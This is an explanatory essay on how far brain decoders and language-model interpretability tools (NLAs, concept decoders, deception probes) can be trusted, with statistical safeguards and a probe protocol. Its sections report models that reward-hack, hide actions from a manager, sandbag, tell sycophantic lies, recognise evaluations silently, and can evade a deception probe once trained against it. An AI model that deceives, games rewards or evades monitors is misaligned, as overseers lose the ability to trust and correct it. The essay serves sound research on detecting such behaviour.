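NLAs can also be useful when the information in their descriptions doesn't come from the activation. In one exercise, an AI agent investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. With an NLA, the agent could discover the source without seeing any training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same knowledge in its weights. The clue is useful to an investigator whether it came from those weights or from the activation, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking about the study at that moment.

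### Answers limited to a few concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the verbaliser receives. An encoder reduces each activation to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the verbaliser, a language model, answers questions using only those. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to it. The two parts first learn together to predict the text that follows a passage, and then the verbaliser learns to answer questions. A separate automated procedure labels the concepts, so a person can inspect what an answer was based on.

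In one experiment, Huang and colleagues gave a Llama model harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts.

This agreement is weaker than it looks because the label also covers full stops and references to future events, and most harmful requests involve something illegal. A useful comparison would be how often the concept appears for harmless requests about the law.

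The decoder's account of a mathematical error has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. Dates or times appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons, and date concepts were among the strongest concepts more than 90% of the time. Meng and others had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which shows that the model was using this information.

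### What each control can rule out

The controls in these studies test different explanations for a good description.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or shuffled recordings | The language model wrote the text unaided | A decoder can pass by describing the stimulus or prompt |
| Input text only | The verbaliser describes the prompt | A real internal state may also be easy to guess from the prompt |
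| Activations from a model that lacks the fact | The verbaliser supplies the fact itself | The verbaliser must be able to read both models |
| A fact absent from the prompt | The verbaliser takes the fact from the prompt | The verbaliser may already know the fact |

*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) repeats a recommendation from Jo and others that noise used as a control should have the same dimensions as the EEG. It also helps to train a second system on noise, as Jo and others did in 2024, since a system trained only on real recordings might fail on noise just because it is unfamiliar. With a verbaliser, researchers can use activations from the wrong prompts as the control, since these look normal but carry the wrong information.

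A verbaliser can fail on another model's activations simply because verbalisers do not transfer easily between models. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbaliser on Llama activations, it scored between 0% and 20%, against 41% to 84% for a Llama verbaliser. These results show that the question alone was not enough to produce the answers, but they also show the difficulty of transfer. Comparing two versions of the same model, only one of which has learned the fact, avoids most of this problem.

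The input-only control matters most for claims about unspoken thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. But some descriptions named the benchmark, which a reader could often guess from the prompt. The researchers therefore also changed the activations. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the number of flags and subtracting it lowered the number, which would not have happened if the descriptions had been based only on the original prompt.

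Huang and colleagues added a concept to the activations while the model processed only the prompt "Hi." Their decoder named the concept much more often than LIT or the model itself did. Neither the prompt nor general knowledge could have supplied the answer, so it must have come from the activations. But the added signal was artificial, and a concept that arises naturally may be weaker or take a different form.

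The closest equivalent in people is to decode something they remember rather than something they see. Horikawa asked participants to recall videos, and for the best participants, the decoded descriptions identified the right video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time. Written cues told participants which video to recall, and because the fMRI signal is slow, activity from reading the cue could have lasted into the recall period. If the decoder had relied on that activity, it should have done well while participants were preparing to recall the video, but for most of them its accuracy during that period was close to chance.

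## When is a readout accurate enough to be called mind reading or lie detection?

In September 2026 the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel publicised Brain-IT, a system that reconstructs photographs from fMRI scans of people looking at them. The institute called it a "mind-reading" model (Jeffay, 2026, *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel*). The reconstructions are better than earlier ones, but "mind reading" suggests finding out what someone is privately thinking, and even perfect copies of the photographs would not show that the system can do this. Accuracy matters more for lie detection, and even when a detector does well in the laboratory, most of the people it flags as lying can still be telling the truth.

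### What Brain-IT reconstructs

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Shirakawa's group had criticised for its lack of variety. The dataset has about 40 hours of scans for each of eight people, who each saw about 9,000 photographs unique to them and 1,000 shared by all eight. The researchers tested the system on the shared photographs and report averages for four people.

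Brain-IT sorts about 40,000 voxels, mostly in visual areas, into 128 groups whose members respond similarly. It uses these groups to predict two sets of image features. It builds a coarse picture from the first set, which describes shapes, colours and layout. The second set describes the photograph's content and guides an image generator that turns the coarse picture into a realistic one.

The table compares Brain-IT with the best earlier result on four of the paper's eight measures. The first two measure how closely the reconstruction matches the photograph's pixels and local structure. The other two are pairwise tests, where chance is 50%.

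| Measure | Best earlier, 40 hours | Brain-IT, 40 hours | Best earlier, 1 hour | Brain-IT, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.322 | 0.386 | 0.224 | 0.331 |
| Structural similarity | 0.431 | 0.486 | 0.420 | 0.473 |
| Pairwise, Inception features | 96.8% | 97.3% | 84.8% | 94.4% |
| Pairwise, CLIP features | 97.5% | 96.4% | 83.5% | 93.0% |

The pairwise scores look nearly perfect, but Shirakawa's group showed that a decoder can score that high while recovering only a photograph's category. The first two measures are better evidence that Brain-IT also recovers some of the layout. The reconstructions are still far from copies, since a correlation of 0.386 corresponds to only about 15% of the variation in the pixels.

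The image generator's final images are easier to recognise than the coarse pictures but slightly less faithful in structure. Structural similarity fell from 0.505 in the coarse pictures to 0.486 in the final images, while the pairwise score on CLIP features rose from 85.8% to 96.4%. Some of that gain came from the content features decoded from the brain, and some may have come from what the generator had learned about how photographs usually look.

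Beliy and colleagues never use the phrase "mind reading" in their main text, and they acknowledge that their system, Brain-IT, sometimes gets content and fine details wrong. They overstate one result by writing in the introduction that Brain-IT beats earlier methods on all standard measures, when their table shows that it does so on seven of eight.

The claim about scanning time was stronger in the publicity than in the paper. Michal Irani, who leads the team, told Jeffay that every other model needs dozens of hours of scans to learn to "read" a new person. But the paper compares Brain-IT with two earlier systems that also used one hour. Its results support the claim that, with one hour of scans, Brain-IT does much better than those two and about as well as several older systems did with 40 hours. Brain-IT also uses that hour only to adapt a system that has already learned from other people's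 scans.

### From photographs to thoughts

News coverage went further. The Russian newspaper Век ran the headline *ИИ научился читать мысли по сканам мозга* ("AI has learned to read thoughts from brain scans", 2026). PCWPlus claimed in its Hungarian headline, *„Gondolatolvasó” AI-t dolgoztak ki kutatók, ami rekonstruálja az emlékképeinket*, that the system reconstructs our memories, although the line beneath correctly refers to pictures that people are looking at.

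Several articles corrected their headlines in the body text. Jeffay notes that nobody has shown Brain-IT reconstructing dreams or arbitrary thoughts. The Ukrainian article *Штучний інтелект наближає нас до технології читання думок* ("AI is bringing us closer to mind-reading technology"), from 24 Канал, adds that some of the realism comes from the image generator. Live Science's headline, *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity and turns them into pictures*, was accurate.

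The language of mind reading came from the researchers and their institute as well as from journalists. Besides the institute's label, Irani had given a 2024 lecture titled *Reading Minds & Machines* about reconstructing images that people had seen. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists among the expected outcomes of the grant behind Brain-IT that "locked-in" patients could communicate their "thoughts/needs". That is a reasonable long-term aim, but an experiment in which people look at photographs does not test it.

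In Tong and Pratte's terms, Brain-IT does "brain reading", and better reconstructions would not change that.

### Conditions that the phrase leaves out

d’Oleire Uquillas, in *Reading Minds (Almost)*, describes a similar system at Princeton that produced a picture about 15 seconds after the person saw the original. The article ends with a list of limits that many headlines omit. The person has to lie in a large and expensive scanner, the system needs training data from that person, and it reconstructs what they see rather than arbitrary thoughts or memories.

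The person also has to cooperate. In the 2023 study that decoded stories from fMRI, participants could defeat the decoder by telling themselves a different story. Scientific American covered the study under a headline about a glimpse into "your thoughts", but the study's senior author, Alexander Huth, described the output as a "gist" of the story the person had heard.

Most decoders also depend on a limited set of possible answers, including in one of the best examples of decoding a private thought. In Scientific American's *The Mechanics of Mind Reading*, a volunteer recalls feeling about to be "mentally naked" on entering a scanner so that a colleague, Martin Monti, could read their mind. In a study published in 2010, Monti and others asked people yes-or-no questions, which they answered by imagining playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. One patient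 diagnosed as vegetative answered five of six questions correctly.

That experiment deserves to be called "mind reading" more than Brain-IT does, because nobody could have learned the answers by looking at what was in front of the patient. But the researchers had agreed on the code in advance, and it allowed only two messages. A person who didn't want to answer could have imagined something else.

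### Lie detection in the scanner

A lie detector has to work on people who do not want it to. In 2005 Kozel and others had participants take either a ring or a watch, then deny having taken either one. They developed their method on 30 people and tested it on 31 others. It identified the correct object for 28 of the 31, or 90%. But everyone in the study had taken something and lied about it, so the method only had to choose between two objects, and the study could not measure how often it would wrongly flag an innocent person.

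A 2009 study by Kozel and others included innocent people. The method flagged all nine participants who had carried out a mock act of sabotage, but also 10 of the 15 who had not, so it was right about 14 of 24 people, or 58%.

Countermeasures can reduce accuracy too. In 2011 Ganis and others used fMRI to detect whether people were concealing that they recognised a personally important date. The test was right for every participant who cooperated, but accuracy fell to 33% when participants used a simple covert technique the researchers had taught them.

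Laboratory lies may also differ from real ones. The participants lied because researchers told them to, and they had little to lose. The brain regions involved also respond to effort, attention and conflicting impulses, so a scan that distinguishes lying from telling the truth may be detecting the difficulty of the task. It might then wrongly classify an honest person as lying because they struggled with a confusing question.

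A US court considered these problems in *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist charged with health-care fraud, wanted to present fMRI evidence that he had not intended to cheat. Steven Laken, head of the lie-detection company Cephos, had scanned him while he answered questions about two sets of billing practices. The results indicated that he was truthful about one and deceptive about the other. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and scanned him again with shorter questions, and the new result indicated that he was truthful.

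Retesting only after a bad result makes a favourable one more likely, as trying many probes does. If a test wrongly clears 10% of liars, independently retesting the other 90% once raises the total cleared to 19%.

In 2010 a magistrate judge recommended excluding Semrau's brain scan evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion in 2012. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists had not generally accepted it for use in court. Laken's studies had covered people aged 18 to 50, while Semrau was 63. Laken also conceded that the scans could not show whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau had been truthful overall. Semrau had arranged the test without telling the prosecution, so he risked little if the results were unfavorable.

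The court needed to know how often the test would be wrong about someone like Semrau in circumstances like his, and the laboratory studies could not show this. The ruling did not establish that fMRI can never detect lies.

### Deception probes

Language models make it easier to collect examples of lies, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published linear probes for strategic deception, which they defined as trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They trained their main probe on activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed true statements, after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. Because the statements were the same under both instructions, the probe could not succeed by separating true sentences from false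 ones, though it could have learned to detect the instruction.

The researchers therefore tested the probe in other situations. In one, the model played a stock trader who had used an illegal tip and then hid this from a manager. In others, the model deliberately underperformed on a test or played characters who had a reason to lie. The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

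The 1% false-alarm rate was measured on chats that had nothing to do with deception. Honest answers from a model under pressure to lie are probably harder to classify. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses in that situation followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only about 56% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 would catch about 98%. The real distributions may look different, but a false-alarm rate measured on recipes and homework questions is not enough to judge a probe meant for suspicious cases. Goldowsky-Dill and others concluded that the probes were not yet good enough for a robust defence.

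Later tests included other kinds of lies. In late 2025 Kretschmar and others assembled more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. They found that existing detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lies, particularly when it was impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model was lying. In Ying and colleagues' study, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lies. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 3% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

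These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the researchers labelled different behaviours as "deception". These include following an instruction to be dishonest, hiding an action, and agreeing with a user when the model would otherwise answer differently. A probe may detect one of these reliably and miss another, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers labelled the lies.

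### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a deception probe really does catch 95% of deceptive answers and raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones. A company uses it on 100,000 answers, of which one in 1,000 is deceptive:

- Of the 100 deceptive answers, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 honest answers, it flags 999.

Only about 9% of the alarms (95 of 1,094) are correct. If half of the answers were deceptive, as in many test sets, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct when one answer in 1,000 is deceptive.

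In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test were calibrated to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail, so only 0.5% of those who failed would be spies.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for choosing which answers to review. In the example, reviewers would have to read about 1% of the answers to find 95% of the deceptive ones. That may be well worth the effort if a review takes a minute and a missed lie is harmful. But because many of the alarms are false, an alarm alone would be poor grounds for announcing that a model had lied.

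A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 90 deceptive answers and 10 honest ones would trigger both alarms, so 90% of the double alarms would be correct. Two probes trained on similar data are unlikely to be that independent. Real use is harder still because nobody knows how often models deceive.

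### "Thoughts" and "beliefs" in announcements

In May 2026, Anthropic announced its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The announcement describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts. It uses cautious wording for some findings, such as that NLAs "suggested" that models believed they were being tested more often than they let on. For others it is more definite, saying that when a model cheated on a training task, NLAs "revealed" that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

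"Revealed" is too strong a word for a description that nobody has confirmed by another method. Further down, Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and many of those that could be checked in its paper were wrong. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and try to confirm findings by other methods.

The announcement also states that, according to NLAs, Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website is below 1%, but the paper gives 4% for ordinary coding sessions, which are a closer comparison. The difference between 4% and 26% is still large, though some of it may come from recognisable features of the benchmark's text.

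There is still a serious case for using words such as "thinks" and "believes". The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is legitimate to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. "The model believes it is being tested" is shorter than any technical description, and it lets us predict that the model will act differently when it sees no signs of a test. Some interventions also support this usage. Swapping "spider" for "ant" had the effect one would expect if the model had been thinking of a spider in at least a functional sense.

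NLAs also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. In an auditing exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated investigator to discover it without access to the training data. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

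These are good reasons to use the tools, but they do not justify calling every description a thought. The investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. In the wrong-language case, the researchers could check the training data, so their conclusion did not depend on whether the NLA had described the model's thinking correctly. The shorthand is most defensible when researchers have tested the particular state by intervening on it and say what they measured before they say what the model "thought".

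### Wording that fits the evidence

"Mind reading" in its everyday sense would require decoding private thoughts from an open-ended range of possibilities, without the person's help. None of the brain decoders discussed here does this. "Lie detection" would require known error rates for lies that people or models tell without being instructed to, in the setting where the detector will be used. Results that fall short of these standards can be described in narrower terms.

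| Evidence | Wording for a brain | Wording for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on new items similar to the training set | "The system reconstructed features of photographs that people were viewing." | "The probe separated instructed lies from honest answers on these prompts." |
| Also accurate on new kinds of material, and better than a decoder given simple inputs | "Activity in these areas carries information about many kinds of pictures." | "The activations carry information about honesty that the wording does not readily provide." |
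| Changing the activity changes behaviour as predicted | "This area contributes to judgements of motion." | "The model used this information to answer the question." |
| Known error rates and a realistic estimate of how common lies are | "About one in ten people who fail this test are lying." | "About 9% of the flagged answers are deceptive." |
| Independent confirmation of something nobody could see in the input | "The scan showed which of two answers a cooperating patient chose." | "The description pointed to a fault that we then found in the training data." |

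## Which safeguards from neuroscience carry over to language models?

Most of the safeguards that neuroscientists developed for decoders also work on language models, and several are cheaper there.

| Safeguard | Failure it catches | Form for a language model | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent selection | Scores inflated by picking the best layer, position or threshold | Nested cross-validation, then new prompts for the final score | More prompts and computing | Confounds that the new prompts share |
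| Permutation and random-network nulls | Luck, and information already present in the words | Shuffled labels, and copies of the network with random weights | Low for shuffling, one new set of activations per random copy | Information that the trained network computes but never uses |
| Confound control | A decoder that reads a correlated variable | Balanced training texts, and edits that change only the nuisance | Writing and checking the edits | Confounds that nobody thought of |
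| Held-out stimulus families | Near-copies and narrow training sets | Leaving out whole topics, templates or datasets | Several datasets with consistent labels | Shortcuts common to every family |
| Noise or input-only controls | Text that a generative model made up or took from the prompt | Activations from the wrong prompt, and a second model that gets only the text | One or two extra runs | Real states that are easy to guess from the prompt |
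| Causal tests | Decodable information that the model does not use | Swapping or removing a direction, compared with random directions | Low, but requires access to the model's internals | Backup routes, and effects through routes the model does not normally use |
| Preregistration | Choices made after seeing the results | A dated plan, with test prompts written afterwards | Planning time | Poor designs, and unreported trial runs |

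Of the safeguards from neuroscience, permutation tests lose the most value when applied to language models, because a probe can beat shuffled labels just by picking up traces of the words. Comparisons with random networks have to replace them for many purposes. Causal tests gain the most value, but outsiders can't run them on a closed commercial model unless the company helps.

Preregistration also needs a change to work for language models. Researchers who preregister publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the results, whatever they are. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* recommends registered reports for preclinical neuroscience. Experiments in that field are slow, so the date on a plan is evidence that the researcher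 wrote it before seeing the results. A probing experiment can take minutes, so a researcher could run it first and register it afterwards. A dated plan is more convincing if it predates the test prompts or the model's release.

### One model is a sample of one

A brain study usually tests a dozen people or more, because researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general. A probing study may use thousands of prompts but only one trained model, much like a very long scan of one person. Testing many prompts can show that a result holds for similar prompts in that model, but not whether it holds for other models or for the same model trained again from a different seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

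This matters a great deal for a claim such as "language models represent truth", but not to a company that wants to monitor its own model.

Even when a study tests many people, a decoding accuracy that is above chance on average does not mean that the effect is typical of the population, as Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) showed in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*. Researchers often draw that conclusion after computing an accuracy for each person and finding, with a t-test, that the average is significantly above chance.

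A decoder's true accuracy, the score it would get with unlimited data, can't fall below chance, because a brain region can't contain less than no information. (Measured accuracies do fall below chance, through noise or because something changed between scanning sessions.) If the average true accuracy across people is exactly at chance, then everyone's must be at chance. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average is at chance therefore shows only that some people have the effect. The same test would support a stronger conclusion about an ordinary difference in brain activity, which can be positive in some people and negative in others.

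Suppose the true decoding accuracy is 70% in a fifth of the population and 50%, or chance, in everyone else. The average is 54%, which a t-test on enough people will show to be significantly above chance, although decoding is at chance in four out of five people. In simulations by Allefeld and colleagues, the test became more likely to give a significant result as people's responses became less consistent.

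They propose estimating how common the effect is. Their method uses the lowest accuracy in the sample, m. If a share γ of the population has the effect, then

P(all N people score at least m) ≤ [(1 − γ) × p + γ]^N

where p is the probability that a person without the effect scores at least m by luck. Researchers can rule out any γ for which the right-hand side is 5% or less. With perfect data, p is zero and the largest share they can rule out is 0.05^(1/N). That is 5% for one person, 47% for four, 55% for five and 78% for twelve.

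Allefeld and colleagues suggest that a "typical" effect should mean one that a majority of the population has. Showing this at the 5% significance level takes at least five people. If only half of the population had the effect, five randomly chosen people would all have it about 3% of the time, and four would about 6% of the time.

In scans of 12 people who had viewed pictures from four categories, the method detected category information in about 27% of voxels, compared with about 14% for the t-test. In about half of the voxels where the method detected this information, the data supported the conclusion that more than 70% of the population has the effect, the highest share the analysis could have shown.

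The same arithmetic applies to models. A perfect result in one model shows that more than 5% of comparable models have the effect, and perfect results in five seeds show that more than 55% do. For five seeds of one small model, the comparable models are only those with the same design and training data. Five models from different companies are more varied, but they are not a random sample of any population, and much of their training text may overlap.

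With networks, a researcher can make the t-test meaningful by taking a probe's score on the trained network and subtracting the score of the same kind of probe on a copy with random weights. This difference can be negative, so a t-test across seeds can show whether the average advantage is above zero.

### What changes from seed to seed

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways a finding might hold in another model. A part of the other model might match the part originally studied in its function, its position, the stage of training at which it appears, its connections to other parts, or its geometry.

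Trott tested two of these on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. Trott looked for heads that mostly attend to the token just before the current one, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The largest size tested had 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A curve based on the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The position of these heads varied considerably more, both between seeds and between sizes.

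*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words. Across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, performance developed in much the same way, but the important heads were in different layers. These are small models, and attention heads are not probes, but the results suggest treating "the information is in layer 17" as a statement about one trained network unless it also holds for other seeds.

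Retraining only the probe measures how much scores vary between probes on a single model. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports scores of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for three probes trained with different seeds on the same Gemma model. The scores listed for the seven models are all multiples of 1/48 after rounding, which suggests that the test set had only 48 items. Differences this large are a good reason to average over several probes, but the average would still describe only that one Gemma model.

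The results of a random control can also vary from draw to draw. As a comparison for the attention heads under study, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled a random set of heads in a Pythia model, which raised the model's test score from its normal 4% to 36%. With eight other random sets, the score averaged 8% and never exceeded 28%, so the original control was an extreme case. The paper recommends at least five random draws whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

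### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. *Power failure* (2013) found that neuroscience studies had very low power, with a median of 21%. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies and argues that no single figure describes the field, because power varied widely between subfields and was lowest where the pooled evidence showed no effect. For neuroimaging, *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* cites a median of 8% from the 2013 analysis.

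Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If R is the odds that a tested effect is real and α is the significance threshold, then

share of significant results that are real = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Suppose one in five tested effects is real, so the pre-study odds R are 0.25, and the significance threshold α is 0.05. Then 80% of significant results reflect real effects at 80% power, 51% at 21% power, and 29% at 8% power.

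Significant results from small test sets can also overstate a probe's accuracy. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 60% and the test set has 40 items with two equally common labels. The probe needs at least 26 correct answers, or 65%, to beat chance at the 5% level. This will happen a little under a third of the time, and the reported accuracy will then always be too high.

More prompts usually fix low statistical power within a single language model, except when the behaviour is so rare that researchers have few examples. They don't increase power across models. With only four seeds, the method of Allefeld and colleagues cannot show that most seeds have an effect, even with a million prompts for each.

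### Seventy teams and one dataset

Results also depend on who analyses the data. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI data and nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The data came from 108 people making risky decisions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). No two teams chose the same analysis. Depending on the hypothesis, about 6% to 84% of teams reported a significant effect (*The Failure of Blobology*).

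The teams in this study disagreed less than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that fMRI results depend on the analyst. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, point out that most teams' full statistical maps were similar and differed mainly in strength. Much of the conflict arose when teams applied a cutoff, since a region could fall just above it in one analysis and just below it in another. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had themselves found significant agreement when they pooled the teams' results. Taylor and colleagues recommend fading weaker results in figures instead of hiding them. The equivalent for a probe is to plot the score at every layer, with its uncertainty, instead of naming only the layers that passed a test.

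Noël did a similar exercise alone, using 36 pairs of prompt wordings. The disagreement there was more serious, because changing the wording could reverse the direction of the result. A closer equivalent would give many teams the same model and question and let them choose their own prompts, layers and decoders. Language models suit this well because every team can work on an exact copy. One team can also run many reasonable analyses and publish them all.

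### Declaring what an explanation has to answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general framework for such problems. It treats an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a poll, and asks researchers to declare three things:

- the set of questions that the explanation has to answer, and how much each one counts
- the kinds of explanation they will consider, such as linear probes or small groups of components
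- the measure of error.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

where D is the chosen measure. For a probe, each question asks for the label that goes with an activation, and D counts wrong labels. None of those questions asks what would happen if someone changed the activation, so even a perfect score leaves that open.

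The framework separates four kinds of failure. Estimation error means the result changes with the seed, the dataset or the settings. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when researchers present the fact that a variable can be decoded as evidence that the network computes it.

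Researchers should therefore report how much error remains, how much the result varies, which null models they tried and what kind of claim they are making. If several explanations tie, they should report all of them. The paper doesn't require everyone to use its notation, and it notes that many null models take little compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

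Some of the suggested null models suit only certain methods. One applies the same random rotation to all the activations at a layer. An ordinary linear probe trained on the rotated activations would do just as well, because its weights can rotate too. But the rotation is a useful test for the logit lens, which relies on the model's original directions.

### Why better statistics do not settle every question

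The paper's example of non-identifiability is a tiny network that copies its input X (0 or 1) into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

To test the explanation that A produces the output, a researcher fixes B at 0, and the output still equals X. When the researcher fixes A at 0 to test B, the output again equals X. The explanations "A", "B" and "both" all fit perfectly, and a million more inputs would not distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because A and B are equally simple.

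The researcher can tell the explanations apart by changing A and B separately. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. The corresponding test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, so only the explanation that uses both remains.

Large networks often have backup routes like these. The solution is to test more interventions, but nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the routes. Probes have a different version of this problem. Klein found dozens of probes with nearly the same AUROC but very different sensitivity to gender. Restricting the permitted probes, for instance to those whose output stays the same when the nuisance variable is edited, reduces this ambiguity.

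### Five objections

The paper answers five opposing views. Some researchers, for example, expect better methods to solve these problems without a statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.

Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the goal is to find it. The framework fits this view because realists also need evidence that singles out one algorithm. When explanations fit the evidence equally well, others would choose between them by simplicity or similar criteria. The framework allows this, but the example of A and B shows that this method can fail.

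A more modest proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims. That works for observations, but saying that a component carries out a step is a causal claim about what would happen if someone changed that component.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper argues that a benchmark without a null model or a measure of uncertainty can reward a spurious finding, like the apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon. This is true of many benchmarks, but much of the pragmatists' position still stands. A company can meet both requirements by comparing a probe with a simple keyword filter on real traffic and reporting the margin of error, without explaining anything about the network.

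The paper acknowledges that the framework is not meant for exploratory work and that researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. Declaring the questions lets readers see that choice but does not prevent it.

### When developers train against the readout

Researchers can give a network random weights, edit one word of a prompt or one component of an activation, and test as many new prompts as they like. They can also retrain the network, which creates a problem with no close parallel in brain imaging.

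Suppose a deception probe reads the first of two numbers in an activation, and dishonest answers produce (1, 0). A developer trains the model to keep the probe's score low. Training might make the model honest, or it might move the same information to the second number, so that dishonest answers produce (0, 1). The probe's score falls to zero either way, so a low score is no longer independent evidence of honesty.

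Even if a developer never trains on the deception probe directly, trying ten training recipes and keeping the one with the lowest deception score favours recipes that make deception harder for the probe to detect. In neurofeedback, people learn to control a signal decoded from their own brain, but nobody can adjust every connection in a brain to lower a decoder's score, as training can adjust every weight in a model.

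Developers can keep some probes and behavioural tests out of both training and model selection. But a reserved probe may rely on the same direction as a probe used in training and fail along with it. Training a new probe on the final model can reveal information that has moved, if it is still in a form the new probe can read.

### A protocol for one probe study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an open model represents that a question contains a false premise, such as "London, capital of France".

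1. Write down the claim, the kinds of question it covers and the model it applies to. List the layers and token positions to search, the simple inputs for the floor, and likely nuisances such as topic and length. Date the plan.
2. Write matching questions with true and false premises in at least six families, such as capitals, inventors and dates. Keep each matching pair together, and set two families aside.
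3. Choose the layer, position and regularisation on the other families, leaving out one at a time.
4. Score the chosen probe once on the reserved families. Compare it with a decoder that gets only the words, and run the whole procedure on at least 20 networks with random weights.
5. Edit the nuisances without changing whether the premise is false, and measure how far the probe's score moves.
6. Swap or remove the direction between the class averages, and check whether the model accepts more or fewer false premises. Do the same with several random directions. If nothing changes, look for backup copies of the information.
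7. Publish the prompts and the scores from every layer, including the failures.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on at least five seeds before claiming that most training runs produce the result. If other seeds are not available, name the model in the claim.
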